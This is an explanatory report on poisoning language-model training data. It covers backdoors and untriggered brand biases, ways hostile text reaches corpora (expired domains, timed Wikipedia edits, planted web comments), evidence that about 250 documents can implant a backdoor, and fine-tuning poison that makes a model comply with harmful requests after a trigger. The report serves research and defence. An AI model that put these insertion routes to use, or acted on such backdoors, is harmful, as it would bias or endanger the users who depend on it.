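# Lasting bias in language models from poisoned training data, and how it differs from poisoned memory

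## What is changed when a language model is poisoned?

Data poisoning means placing text in a language model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. A language model is a program that predicts text; assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers take most of the training text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so someone with no access to a developer's computers can still influence the model. Poisoning changes the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and shared by everyone who uses the model. The influence can outlast the hostile text because deleting a web page does not change the weights of a model that has already trained on it.

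### How training sets the weights

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training lowers is the loss, the average of minus the log probability over the training text:

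L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and T is the number of tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) writes the loss as a sum over tokens; dividing by T only rescales it. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The training software takes a batch of text, calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch.

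The loss formula doesn't account for who wrote a sentence or whether it is true, so a poisoned document counts the same as an encyclopedia article. Suppose that a made-up code word occurs in a few hundred documents and nowhere else, and that German text follows it every time. The loss on those documents falls when the weights give German a high probability after the code word, and no clean document trains the model to predict anything else there. A false claim about a familiar subject should be harder to teach the model, because plenty of clean text discusses the same subject.

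Pretraining is the first and largest stage, and it uses this loss on text mostly from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a model family whose data and code are all public. The base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on another 50 or 100 billion that included many long documents. A pretrained model continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert, a large base model was given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with unrelated dates and web clutter.

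Post-training turns such a model into an assistant or agent, usually in several steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same next-token loss but applies it to a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers.
- Preference training works on whole answers. People or other models compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely, either through a separate model that scores answers or directly from the pairs (direct preference optimisation, or DPO).
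- Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own attempts, scores them, and raises the probability of what scored well. In the newer form a program does the scoring, for instance by checking a mathematical result or running code against tests.

Base training took about 47 days for the version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters (weights), and post-training took about 9. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning is taking a growing share of the computing used to train the most advanced models. This matters for poisoning because an effect planted in pretraining has to survive all the training that follows.

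### Weights, conversation and memory store

Hostile text can also steer a model that nobody has poisoned. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and each answer depends on both the weights and the text in the model's input, which can include the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and any web page or file that the software has fetched. Models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection, such as hiding an instruction in a page that the model was only supposed to summarise. The injected text affects the current conversation, and its direct effect ends when it drops out of the model's input.

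A memory store falls between those two cases. It holds text outside the weights that the model is given when it answers: saved notes about a user, past conversations, or passages that the software retrieves from a document database (retrieval-augmented generation). Microsoft (2026), in a report on companies trying to get chat assistants to recommend them, described assistant memory as saved facts that persist across sessions and that the user can inspect and delete. A planted note can therefore steer later conversations without changing the weights, and it affects only the people whose assistant reads that store.

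Writers use "memory" both for text stored outside the model and for the model's weights, which causes confusion. Microsoft's post on recommendations used "AI memory poisoning" for planting notes in the outside store. In research on detecting tampered models published the same month, Microsoft found that these models memorise parts of their training data in their weights and can reproduce them. It is safer to say "memory store" for the outside text, "memory-store poisoning" for an attack on it, and "weights" for whatever training has left behind. The difference matters in practice because an owner can read a store entry by entry and remove a bad one, but no single number in the weights corresponds to a single poisoned document.

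The term "poisoning" is also ambiguous. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some researchers use it only for altered training data, while others also use it when the attacker runs the training and hands over a finished model. They call this second case model poisoning. It gives the attacker far more power, because they can change the loss as well as the text. Results from model poisoning do not necessarily apply to an outsider who can only publish documents.

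### Backdoors and untriggered biases

A backdoor is an implanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a string of characters or a situation. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless example in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They resumed pretraining an open 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and mixed in documents that switch from English to German after a code word. The resulting model continued English text in English, but switched to German when the code word appeared.

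An untriggered bias appears without a code word in the prompt. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) added invented conversations to the pretraining data in which an assistant always favours one product over a rival, such as one printer brand over another. They wanted the model to name the same brand to anyone who asked for a comparison. They did the same with facts, always choosing the wrong answer as the one the model should favour.

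A backdoor has no effect until someone supplies the trigger. That person is often the attacker, who may supply it directly or through a web page that the model will read. An untriggered bias, by contrast, affects every user who raises the subject, and they have no reason to suspect anything because a preference for one printer looks like an ordinary opinion.

Some published attacks fall on the border between a backdoor and an untriggered bias. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) used a film title as the trigger for a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative. This is technically a backdoor, but anyone who reviews the film sets it off without knowing. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise tested a trigger made of ordinary text that would turn up by itself on the intended victim's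 computer. A workable test is whether the attacker's chosen subject is enough to bring out the behaviour for any user. By this test, the film title acts as an untriggered bias, while the text on the victim's computer remains a trigger because other users would seldom produce it.

### Measures

The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the implanted behaviour appears. For the language switch, it is the percentage of continuations after the code word that come out in German. It should be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model, which may also produce the behaviour occasionally. The rate also depends on how many attempts count as one test. Hu and colleagues drew 32 attempts per prompt and counted a success if at least one showed the behaviour, reasoning that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attack needs to work only once. A backdoor that fired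 independently in 5% of attempts would have a success rate of about 81% by this count.

Accuracy on clean inputs measures how often the model behaves properly when the trigger is absent. Souly and colleagues measured it by counting the untriggered continuations that stayed in the original language. Fendley and colleagues use a broader measure, clean performance, which is how closely the poisoned model matches an unpoisoned one on the ordinary tasks the tester cares about.

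Accuracy on near-miss triggers measures how narrow the backdoor is. The tester inserts a string that resembles the trigger and counts how often the model still behaves normally. In the language-switch experiment, poisoning did not lower this figure, so the backdoor was precise. Microsoft's detection work, however, found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often set off the behaviour, and in some models a single token from it was enough. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, because the first used a distinct lookalike and the second used fragments of the real trigger. Both tests matter to a defender, because a trigger is easier to find if approximate guesses work.

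Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to some model. It is the exponential of the average loss defined above, so a text whose tokens each have a probability of 1% has a perplexity of 100. Researchers use it when the implanted behaviour is gibberish, which is a harmless stand-in for worse behaviour and can be measured without any post-training. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to measure the perplexity of each answer and counted anything above 100 as gibberish. Souly and colleagues instead measured how much perplexity rose when the trigger was present and treated a rise of more than 50 as a noticeable breakdown, so figures from the two studies are hard to compare.

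None of these quite fits an untriggered bias, because there is no trigger to add or remove. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of answers, one favouring the planted brand and one favouring its rival, and counted a success when the model gave the first a higher probability. This detects a preference but does not show how often a user would read the biased answer, because a model can rank one sentence above another and in practice write neither.

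Researchers measure the amount of poison either as a count of poisoned documents or as a rate, which is their share of the training data. The same count is a smaller rate in a larger corpus. Researchers have disputed which measure to use since Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes. Persistence means that the implanted behaviour survives later training on clean data.

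### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so a backdoored model can score the same as an unpoisoned one if none of the questions contains the trigger. Hu and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with at most 0.1% of the data poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that issue computer commands. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests of common sense and school science, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. After post-training, the models with the more effective kind of poison got the first word of a command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the unpoisoned model. The unpoisoned comparison was a single training run, so gaps this small are little evidence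 that the poison helped or hurt. The poisoned models never showed the planted behaviour on the ordinary command test, and they showed it in at most 0.06% of samples on copies of the attack prompts without the trigger.

Random testing does not help much either. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token strings, and a tester who does not know the trigger has no obvious place to start. Loose triggers shrink the search, but it is still too large for a normal benchmark.

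Standard benchmarks miss an untriggered bias, such as a preference for one brand of printer, because they don't include questions about which printer to buy. Anyone who asks the model that question can see its answer. It is harder to show that the preference came from planted text, because clean training data also contains opinions about printers and may favour one brand.

### From damaged classifiers to the present attacker

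Early poisoning attacks aimed simply to make a model less accurate. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) built on studies of simple anomaly detectors from 2006 onwards and attacked a classifier that told pairs of handwritten digits apart. One planted example among about a hundred raised its error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Their attacker knew the learning method and the training data, and the victim would have noticed the result. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor its data. With about 50 planted images in a set of some 600,000, they made face-recognition systems identify people as a chosen person more than 90% of the time when a particular pattern was present. Accuracy was otherwise normal, which made the attack hard to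 notice. Wallace and colleagues applied hidden poisoning to text. Fifty examples that never mentioned a particular film title flipped 49% of negative test sentences about the film to positive, while general accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.7%. They also steered a small language model, though less reliably. After training with 150 examples that never mentioned a certain phone, nearly 20% of the model's sentences about that phone were negative.

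Experiments on pretraining now mostly assume an attacker like the one in Chen and colleagues' work. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker write documents with any content up to a fixed budget, usually 0.1% of the corpus. The attacker does not know the model's architecture or how it splits text into tokens, and cannot control when in training the documents appear or how the model is post-trained. In Hu and colleagues' work, the attacker also does not know the finished agent's conversation format or the software that will surround it. These studies usually put post-training data out of the attacker's reach because developers curate it more closely. However, Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data and noted that outside contractors often supply it. They consider the practical feasibility of that route less well studied.

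These limits make the attacker fairly weak, except that the experimenters put the poisoned documents into the corpus themselves, at random positions, after the clean data was ready. A real attacker would first have to get the text collected and then get it past any filtering the developer applies.

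## How does hostile text get into a pretraining corpus?

Developers discard much of the web text they collect. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 9.67 billion web documents, and their final pretraining mix contained 3.15 billion.

### From web page to training set

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to more pages. Many developers don't run their own crawler and instead use the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and publishes the results. Its pages supplied 76.1% of the tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining mix. Common Crawl stores each page's HTML, the code a website sends to a browser. It does not run the scripts in that code, so the archive lacks anything a script would add after the page loads.

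An extraction program then turns the HTML into plain text, keeping the main content and discarding menus and similar elements. The resulting text is filtered, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) describe the filters used for Olmo 3 in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Simple rules remove pages from blocked addresses and pages with an odd length, too many symbols or too much repetition. A language classifier keeps a page if it gives English a probability above 0.65, and the page must also contain at least two very common English words. Finally, a quality classifier scores the page, and the score it needs depends on its topic. All these filters work on whole pages, and none checks for hostile text.

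Deduplication removes repeated text, either whole documents or passages within them. If an attacker pastes one paragraph into thousands of different pages, the pages would not count as duplicate documents, but a search for repeated passages could still find the paragraph. *Olmo 3*'s web data comes with repeated passages marked, and *SwaFlow* (2026), which reused the data, reports that these passages appear in 14.3% of the documents but make up only 1.63% of the text.

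### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

For years, researchers assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that altering web-scale datasets was feasible.

Carlini and colleagues began with datasets that are lists of web addresses, mostly of captioned images. Each user of such a dataset downloads the content separately, sometimes years after the list was made. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can put anything at the listed address. A buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets, for $60 a year. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests,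 returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

Expired domains are less of a problem for text from Common Crawl, because it distributes stored copies of pages, which a domain's later owner cannot change. The new owner could still publish hostile text for the next crawl, but so could anyone else with a website.

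Carlini and colleagues' other attack used Wikipedia, which forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but a snapshot that captures a bad edit first keeps it permanently. The snapshot software processed articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could predict to within about an hour when it would reach a given article. Roughly 32% of reverts took longer than that.

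Carlini and colleagues combined the timing errors with 18 months of records on how fast editors reverted changes. They counted an edit as successful if it was still in the article when the snapshot reached it. They estimated that an attacker with the best timing could have put malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves, and they did not expect a real attacker to reach 6.5%, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive addresses. However, the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a few articles could keep trying. Of the 35 smaller language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

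After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten image datasets, those responsible for six of them published cryptographic hashes, which let users check whether a file has changed. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested visiting articles in random order when taking a snapshot, or holding the snapshot back and applying the reverts that trusted moderators make in the meantime. They estimated that allowing a day for reverts instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Common Crawl is harder to protect because nobody moderates the web as a whole, and there is no trusted version of a page to compare with.

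### How much of the data is Wikipedia?

Published figures for Wikipedia's share of pretraining data differ by a factor of more than a thousand. According to Carlini and colleagues, Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger collection. Since then, the web portion of training sets has grown faster than Wikipedia. *OLMo* (2024) and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) both list about 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, though the second figure includes Wikibooks. That is just under 0.1% of the second corpus's 3.9 trillion tokens. *SwaFlow* gives a share of 0.04% for Olmo 3's corpus.

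Wikipedia's measured share also depends on the unit. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of Olmo 3's data, but they counted documents, while *SwaFlow* counted tokens. Wikipedia articles averaged about 600 tokens in the data for OLMo 2, while the web documents in Olmo 3's pool averaged about 840. Developers can also repeat sources they value. *Dolma* (2024) describes this as common practice for reference works and reports a test of a mix in which Wikipedia, books and scientific papers counted double. Wikipedia can therefore be a larger share of what a model trains on than of the text the developer collected.

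Whether Wikipedia's small share of a corpus protects a model depends on how the amount of poison needed grows with the corpus. Zhang and colleagues cited the 6.5% estimate to show that poisoning at web scale is practical, but in Olmo 3's corpus, all of Wikipedia would supply less than half of the 0.1% they usually poisoned. However, 6.5% of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles is about 400,000 documents, and Souly and colleagues needed only about 250. If the number of documents matters rather than their share of the corpus, Wikipedia is still large enough to be dangerous.

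### Comments on ordinary websites

Many ordinary websites let visitors post comments, so an attacker can add text to pages that belong to other people. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how often such text would reach a training set. Their method, which they named HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an attacker can add text to a page. P(captured) is the chance that the added text is still there after crawling and extraction, and P(not filtered) is the chance that the page passes the filters. Each probability applies only to the pages that passed the step before.

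Graf and colleagues took 200 archive files from a Common Crawl release of December 2025 and scanned 181,857 pages, of which 3.4% had comments. They posted nothing on real websites. Instead, they replaced the comments in the stored copies with invented questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and ran the altered pages through Olmo 3's extraction and filtering tools. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed every filter:

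0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For a million crawled pages, the losses at each step look like this:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the planted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

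Deduplicating whole documents made no difference. Graf and colleagues did not report testing deduplication of passages, which would be a greater obstacle to an attacker who reused the same wording. But they point out that a language model can write large numbers of differently worded comments.

Comments get through extraction because websites generally send them as plain text in the page's HTML. Graf and colleagues confirmed this by posting a test comment on a private copy of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments in their tally. The comment appeared intact in the extracted text. The filters then score the page as a whole, and a few dozen words seem to make little difference, so a comment's survival probably depends on the rest of the page. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the altered pages, a difference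 Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. They also had a language model revise hostile comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, but this did not significantly improve survival.

Advertisements also put outsiders' text on web pages, but they almost never reach the training data. Advertising networks usually use a script to fill each slot after the page has loaded, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, most slots filled, but 75.9% of them held a separate frame whose contents the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but it was all automatic topic links or stray code that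 no advertiser had written. The result covers only advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which a site's owner has to approve.

### What would it take to plant 250 documents?

The number of pages an attacker has to try is the number of poisoned pages they want in the corpus divided by the probability that a page is included. For the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study, this comes to about 186,000 pages. Most of those have no comments, so the attacker would post on only about 6,300. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages to allow for lower probabilities, and consider that feasible with automated posting.

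The estimate of 3.4% for injectable pages is probably too high, because it counts all pages with comments, even those where a stranger can't add one. In Graf and colleagues' tally of comment software, at most 23% of the pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. If only those pages count, the probability of inclusion falls to about 0.03% and the number of pages to try rises to about 820,000, which is still within their range. Spam filters and moderators would reduce the probability further, but they can't be detected from a stored page. The crawler also has to revisit the page after the attacker posts the comment and before anyone deletes it. HalfLife leaves this out, since it starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected.

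We also don't know whether 250 such pages would be enough. Souly and colleagues wrote whole documents to implant a behaviour, whereas a planted comment is a few dozen words on a page about something else. Graf and colleagues shifted models' preferences by training them on planted comparisons of brands, but they set the amount of poison as a share of all tokens and did not test 250 pages with one comment each.

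Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia. But that figure counts every document an attacker could reach, and using them all would require posting on every page with comments in the crawl. A comment also adds only a small amount of text to a page, whereas someone who edits Wikipedia can rewrite a whole article.

All these numbers describe one open pipeline. The companies behind the most widely used models do not publish their crawlers or filters, so Graf and colleagues used Common Crawl and Olmo 3's tools instead. A private pipeline could be much safer or much less safe. If a developer removed comments before extraction, P(captured) would fall almost to zero. A developer who wanted text in many languages would not use the English filters, which removed about 60% of the pages that reached them. Some developers have another model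 rewrite web text before training, which destroys gibberish and most triggers but leaves many planted claims in place. The 0.13% figure is good evidence that ordinary filtering does not stop hostile comments, but we can't use it to estimate how many get into the training data of ChatGPT or Claude.

### Campaigns to spoil AI training data

Some people are already trying to poison AI models and say so publicly. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. The data probably includes code with hard-to-spot errors, as Red Hot Cyber reported. Both outlets relied on The Register, a technology news site, whose source said five people were involved, some of whom work for major American AI companies. The anonymous organisers want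 to make AI models worse and were encouraged by Souly and colleagues' result, which Anthropic and its partners published in October 2025. That result concerned narrow backdoors and does not imply that a few bad documents would make a model worse at everything.

A larger group, the subreddit r/poisonai, also started in January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd news stories, hoping AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes the aim as showing how readily these systems present falsehoods as fact. Reddit told AdNews (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026) that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire.

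Other people mainly want to punish crawlers that ignore instructions to stay out of a site. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes Nepenthes, a program that leads crawlers through an endless maze of pages and can feed them computer-generated gibberish. Its creator wrote it after Facebook's crawler had made more than 30 million requests to a single site. Filters exist largely to remove such text, so Nepenthes may be better at delaying crawlers than at damaging models. Supporters also defend data poisoning on political grounds. An article by academics in Stuff (2026) presents it as a form of civil disobedience and compares it to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls during a labour dispute. States also have motives, and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports early evidence of pro-Kremlin propaganda in AI training data.

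In 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers to search queries, told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a false story that r/poisonai had spread. This is the group's best-known success, but it was not a case of poisoned training data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false news article on the web alongside an unrelated ABC News report, which suggests that the model read the false story while answering. That would not require any change to its weights. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer.

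None of the coverage of these campaigns documents a change in a deployed model's weights. Futurism described the threat from Poison Fountain as theoretical and dependent on scale, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argued that commercial models are hard to poison because companies filter and review their data. An effect could still exist without people outside the companies being able to prove it, because they would need to know that the hostile text was in the training data and show that the model would have behaved differently without it.

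## How much poisoned text does it take?

Researchers used to state how much text an attacker could poison as a poison rate, often 0.1% of the training data. By that measure, large models look safe. Under a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of them would take about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Poisoning the same share of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 3.5 million such documents.

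Dilution protects a large model only if an attack's success depends on the proportion of the training data that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, a few hundred could work against a model of any size, and a bigger corpus would only give the attacker more places to put them.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount of data. They tested each of these eight combinations of model size and data with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random positions in the training data. They trained every version with three random seeds,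 for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 openings of unfamiliar documents, with and without the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, far above their threshold of 50. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.

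The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the successful dose was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

That is the rate for the 13-billion-parameter model. For the 600-million-parameter model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%. The rate was more than twenty times lower for the larger model, but the attack worked equally well on both. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents. The models matched most closely in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

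The number of poisoned documents needed may still grow slowly with corpus size. Souly and colleagues tested no count between 100 and 250, so the attack might have needed just over 100 documents in the smallest corpus, which had 6 billion tokens, and all 250 in the largest. The number needed would then have grown 2.5-fold while the corpus grew 43-fold. At that pace, poisoning a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 530 documents. If the attack instead required a fixed proportion of poisoned documents, it would take about 5,700.

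### Varying the rate and packing the batches

In the main experiment, larger models were trained on more data, except in the runs that used half or double the usual amount. Souly and colleagues therefore also varied the poison rate for a single model, Pythia, which they had used in their language-switch experiment. They trained it for up to 300 further steps at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Runs with lower poison rates took longer to reach a given success rate but needed about the same number of poisoned examples. However, even the lowest of these rates was hundreds of times higher than in the 13-billion-parameter run, so these models were trained on far less clean text between poisoned examples.

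Poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of texts (here 1,024) that produces one update of the weights. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text, and packing the same number of examples into fewer batches provides fewer of those updates. This would seldom hinder a real attacker. If 250 documents were scattered at random among the 143,000 batches of a full Pythia run, there would be about an 80% chance that no two shared a batch.

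The researchers also tested whether a model that has already seen a lot of clean text is harder to poison. They took Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training and trained each version on batches that contained only poison, using the same learning rate (which controls the size of each change to the weights). The attack succeeded after about four batches each time. Four batches hold more than 4,000 examples, far more than 250, as expected from the packing effect. Because the poison was so concentrated, strings resembling the trigger also sometimes set off the backdoor at first.

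### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then poisoned fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta. They wanted the model to refuse harmful requests as usual but comply when the trigger followed the request. Each dataset contained harmless instructions, plus equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests paired with refusals. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

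They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the language switch, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. To summarise the Llama results, they used software that searches for simple formulas and obtained:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86ᵏ)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. As k grows, 0.86ᵏ shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. The size of the dataset matters only slightly. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds three or four to the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate. With the corresponding formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the increase is about five, and the formula for pretraining does not contain n. Souly and colleagues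 caution that many other formulas would fit the same data, so these are not reliable far outside the range they tested.

Other training choices mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In GPT-3.5 Turbo runs with 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In the Llama runs, the attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly through the data. Poison at the start mostly wore off during later clean training. Poison at the end worked with about 100 examples, unless the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then. An attacker who publishes text on the web can't control the learning rate or when the model trains on the poison.

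### Why clean text may not dilute a trigger

A simple counting model shows when dilution should work. Suppose that k poisoned documents follow some phrase with the attacker's text, and m clean documents follow the same phrase with something else. The loss is lowest when the model gives the attacker's text this probability after the phrase:

p = k / (k + m)

For a familiar subject, the number of clean documents, m, grows with the corpus, and the outcome depends on the poisoned share, p. With 250 poisoned documents and 1,000 clean ones, p is 20%. In a corpus ten times as large, there would be about 10,000 clean ones and p would fall to 2.4%. A made-up trigger never occurs in clean text, so m is zero however large the corpus becomes, and the number of poisoned documents, k, only has to be large enough for the model to learn the association.

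With the same batch size and learning rate, a poisoned document moves the weights about as far in a long training run as in a short one. Although the loss is an average over all the text, training changes the weights after every batch, and a larger corpus means more batches. Clean batches provide almost no gradient against the triggered behaviour, so they do little to reverse this change directly.

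Training on clean text can accidentally undo the effect of poisoned documents, because it changes the same weights. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened the language switch. A larger corpus allows more of this weakening because it puts more clean text between poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the average gap was about a billion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter run, compared with 48 million in the 600-million-parameter run.

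The best evidence that dilution can work comes from research on memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts to pretraining data, repeating each one up to 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same additions in both corpora. For the same number of repeats, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised nearly every kind of text less well when trained on the larger corpus. In separate runs, 1-billion-parameter models given the texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end.

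This seems to contradict the experiments with triggers, but the counting model would predict different results because the tasks differ. A biography contains many phrases that also occur in clean text, such as "was born in", so the language model learns other ways to continue them from ordinary documents. It also has to store separate details for each biography, whereas it can learn the same rule from all 250 poisoned documents. The measurements may also explain some of the difference. Wei and colleagues could detect gradual changes in memorisation, while Souly and colleagues mainly checked whether perplexity had passed a threshold, which it did by a wide margin.

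### Does the theory of poisoning support this explanation?

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the damage that poison does to a model's ordinary abilities. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing gibberish or language switches after a trigger, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. For a poison rate ε, it roughly followed a power law:

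Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C · εᵃ

The exponent a was unexpectedly not a whole number. If the training objective changes smoothly with ε, a little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. A clean model at its optimum is at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, so moving the weights a short distance raises the loss in proportion to the square of that distance. The exponent should therefore be 2. Halder and colleagues proved this and then looked for a mechanism that could produce other values.

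Their solution is a simplified model in which rare clean examples carry much of the useful information and a cutoff limits how strongly any one example can affect the result. A higher cutoff preserves more of the information in the rare examples but also gives the poison more influence. The best cutoff depends on the poison rate, and this dependence produces the fractional exponents.

The simplified model has P parameters and D training examples, and each example affects just one parameter. The strength of a clean example exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so a small q means that very strong examples are more common. With a cutoff τ, the damage follows one of two laws, where K, C, A and B are constants:

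| Regime | Damage for cutoff τ | Damage at the best cutoff | When q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional: each parameter gets only a few examples | K·τ^(−q) + C·ε·τ² | proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)) | ε^0.5 |
| Ample data: each parameter gets very many examples | proportional to (A·τ^(−(q−1)) + B·ε·τ)² | proportional to ε^(2−2/q) | ε^1 |

In the high-dimensional regime, most parameters receive no poison. A parameter that does receive some has too few clean examples to outweigh it, so its error is large, and ε only determines how many parameters this happens to. With ample data, every parameter receives both clean and poisoned examples, and the clean ones average out most of the poison's effect. Simulations of the simplified model matched both exponents. The high-dimensional exponent is smaller when q is above about 1.24, so damage in that regime falls more slowly as the poison becomes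 rarer.

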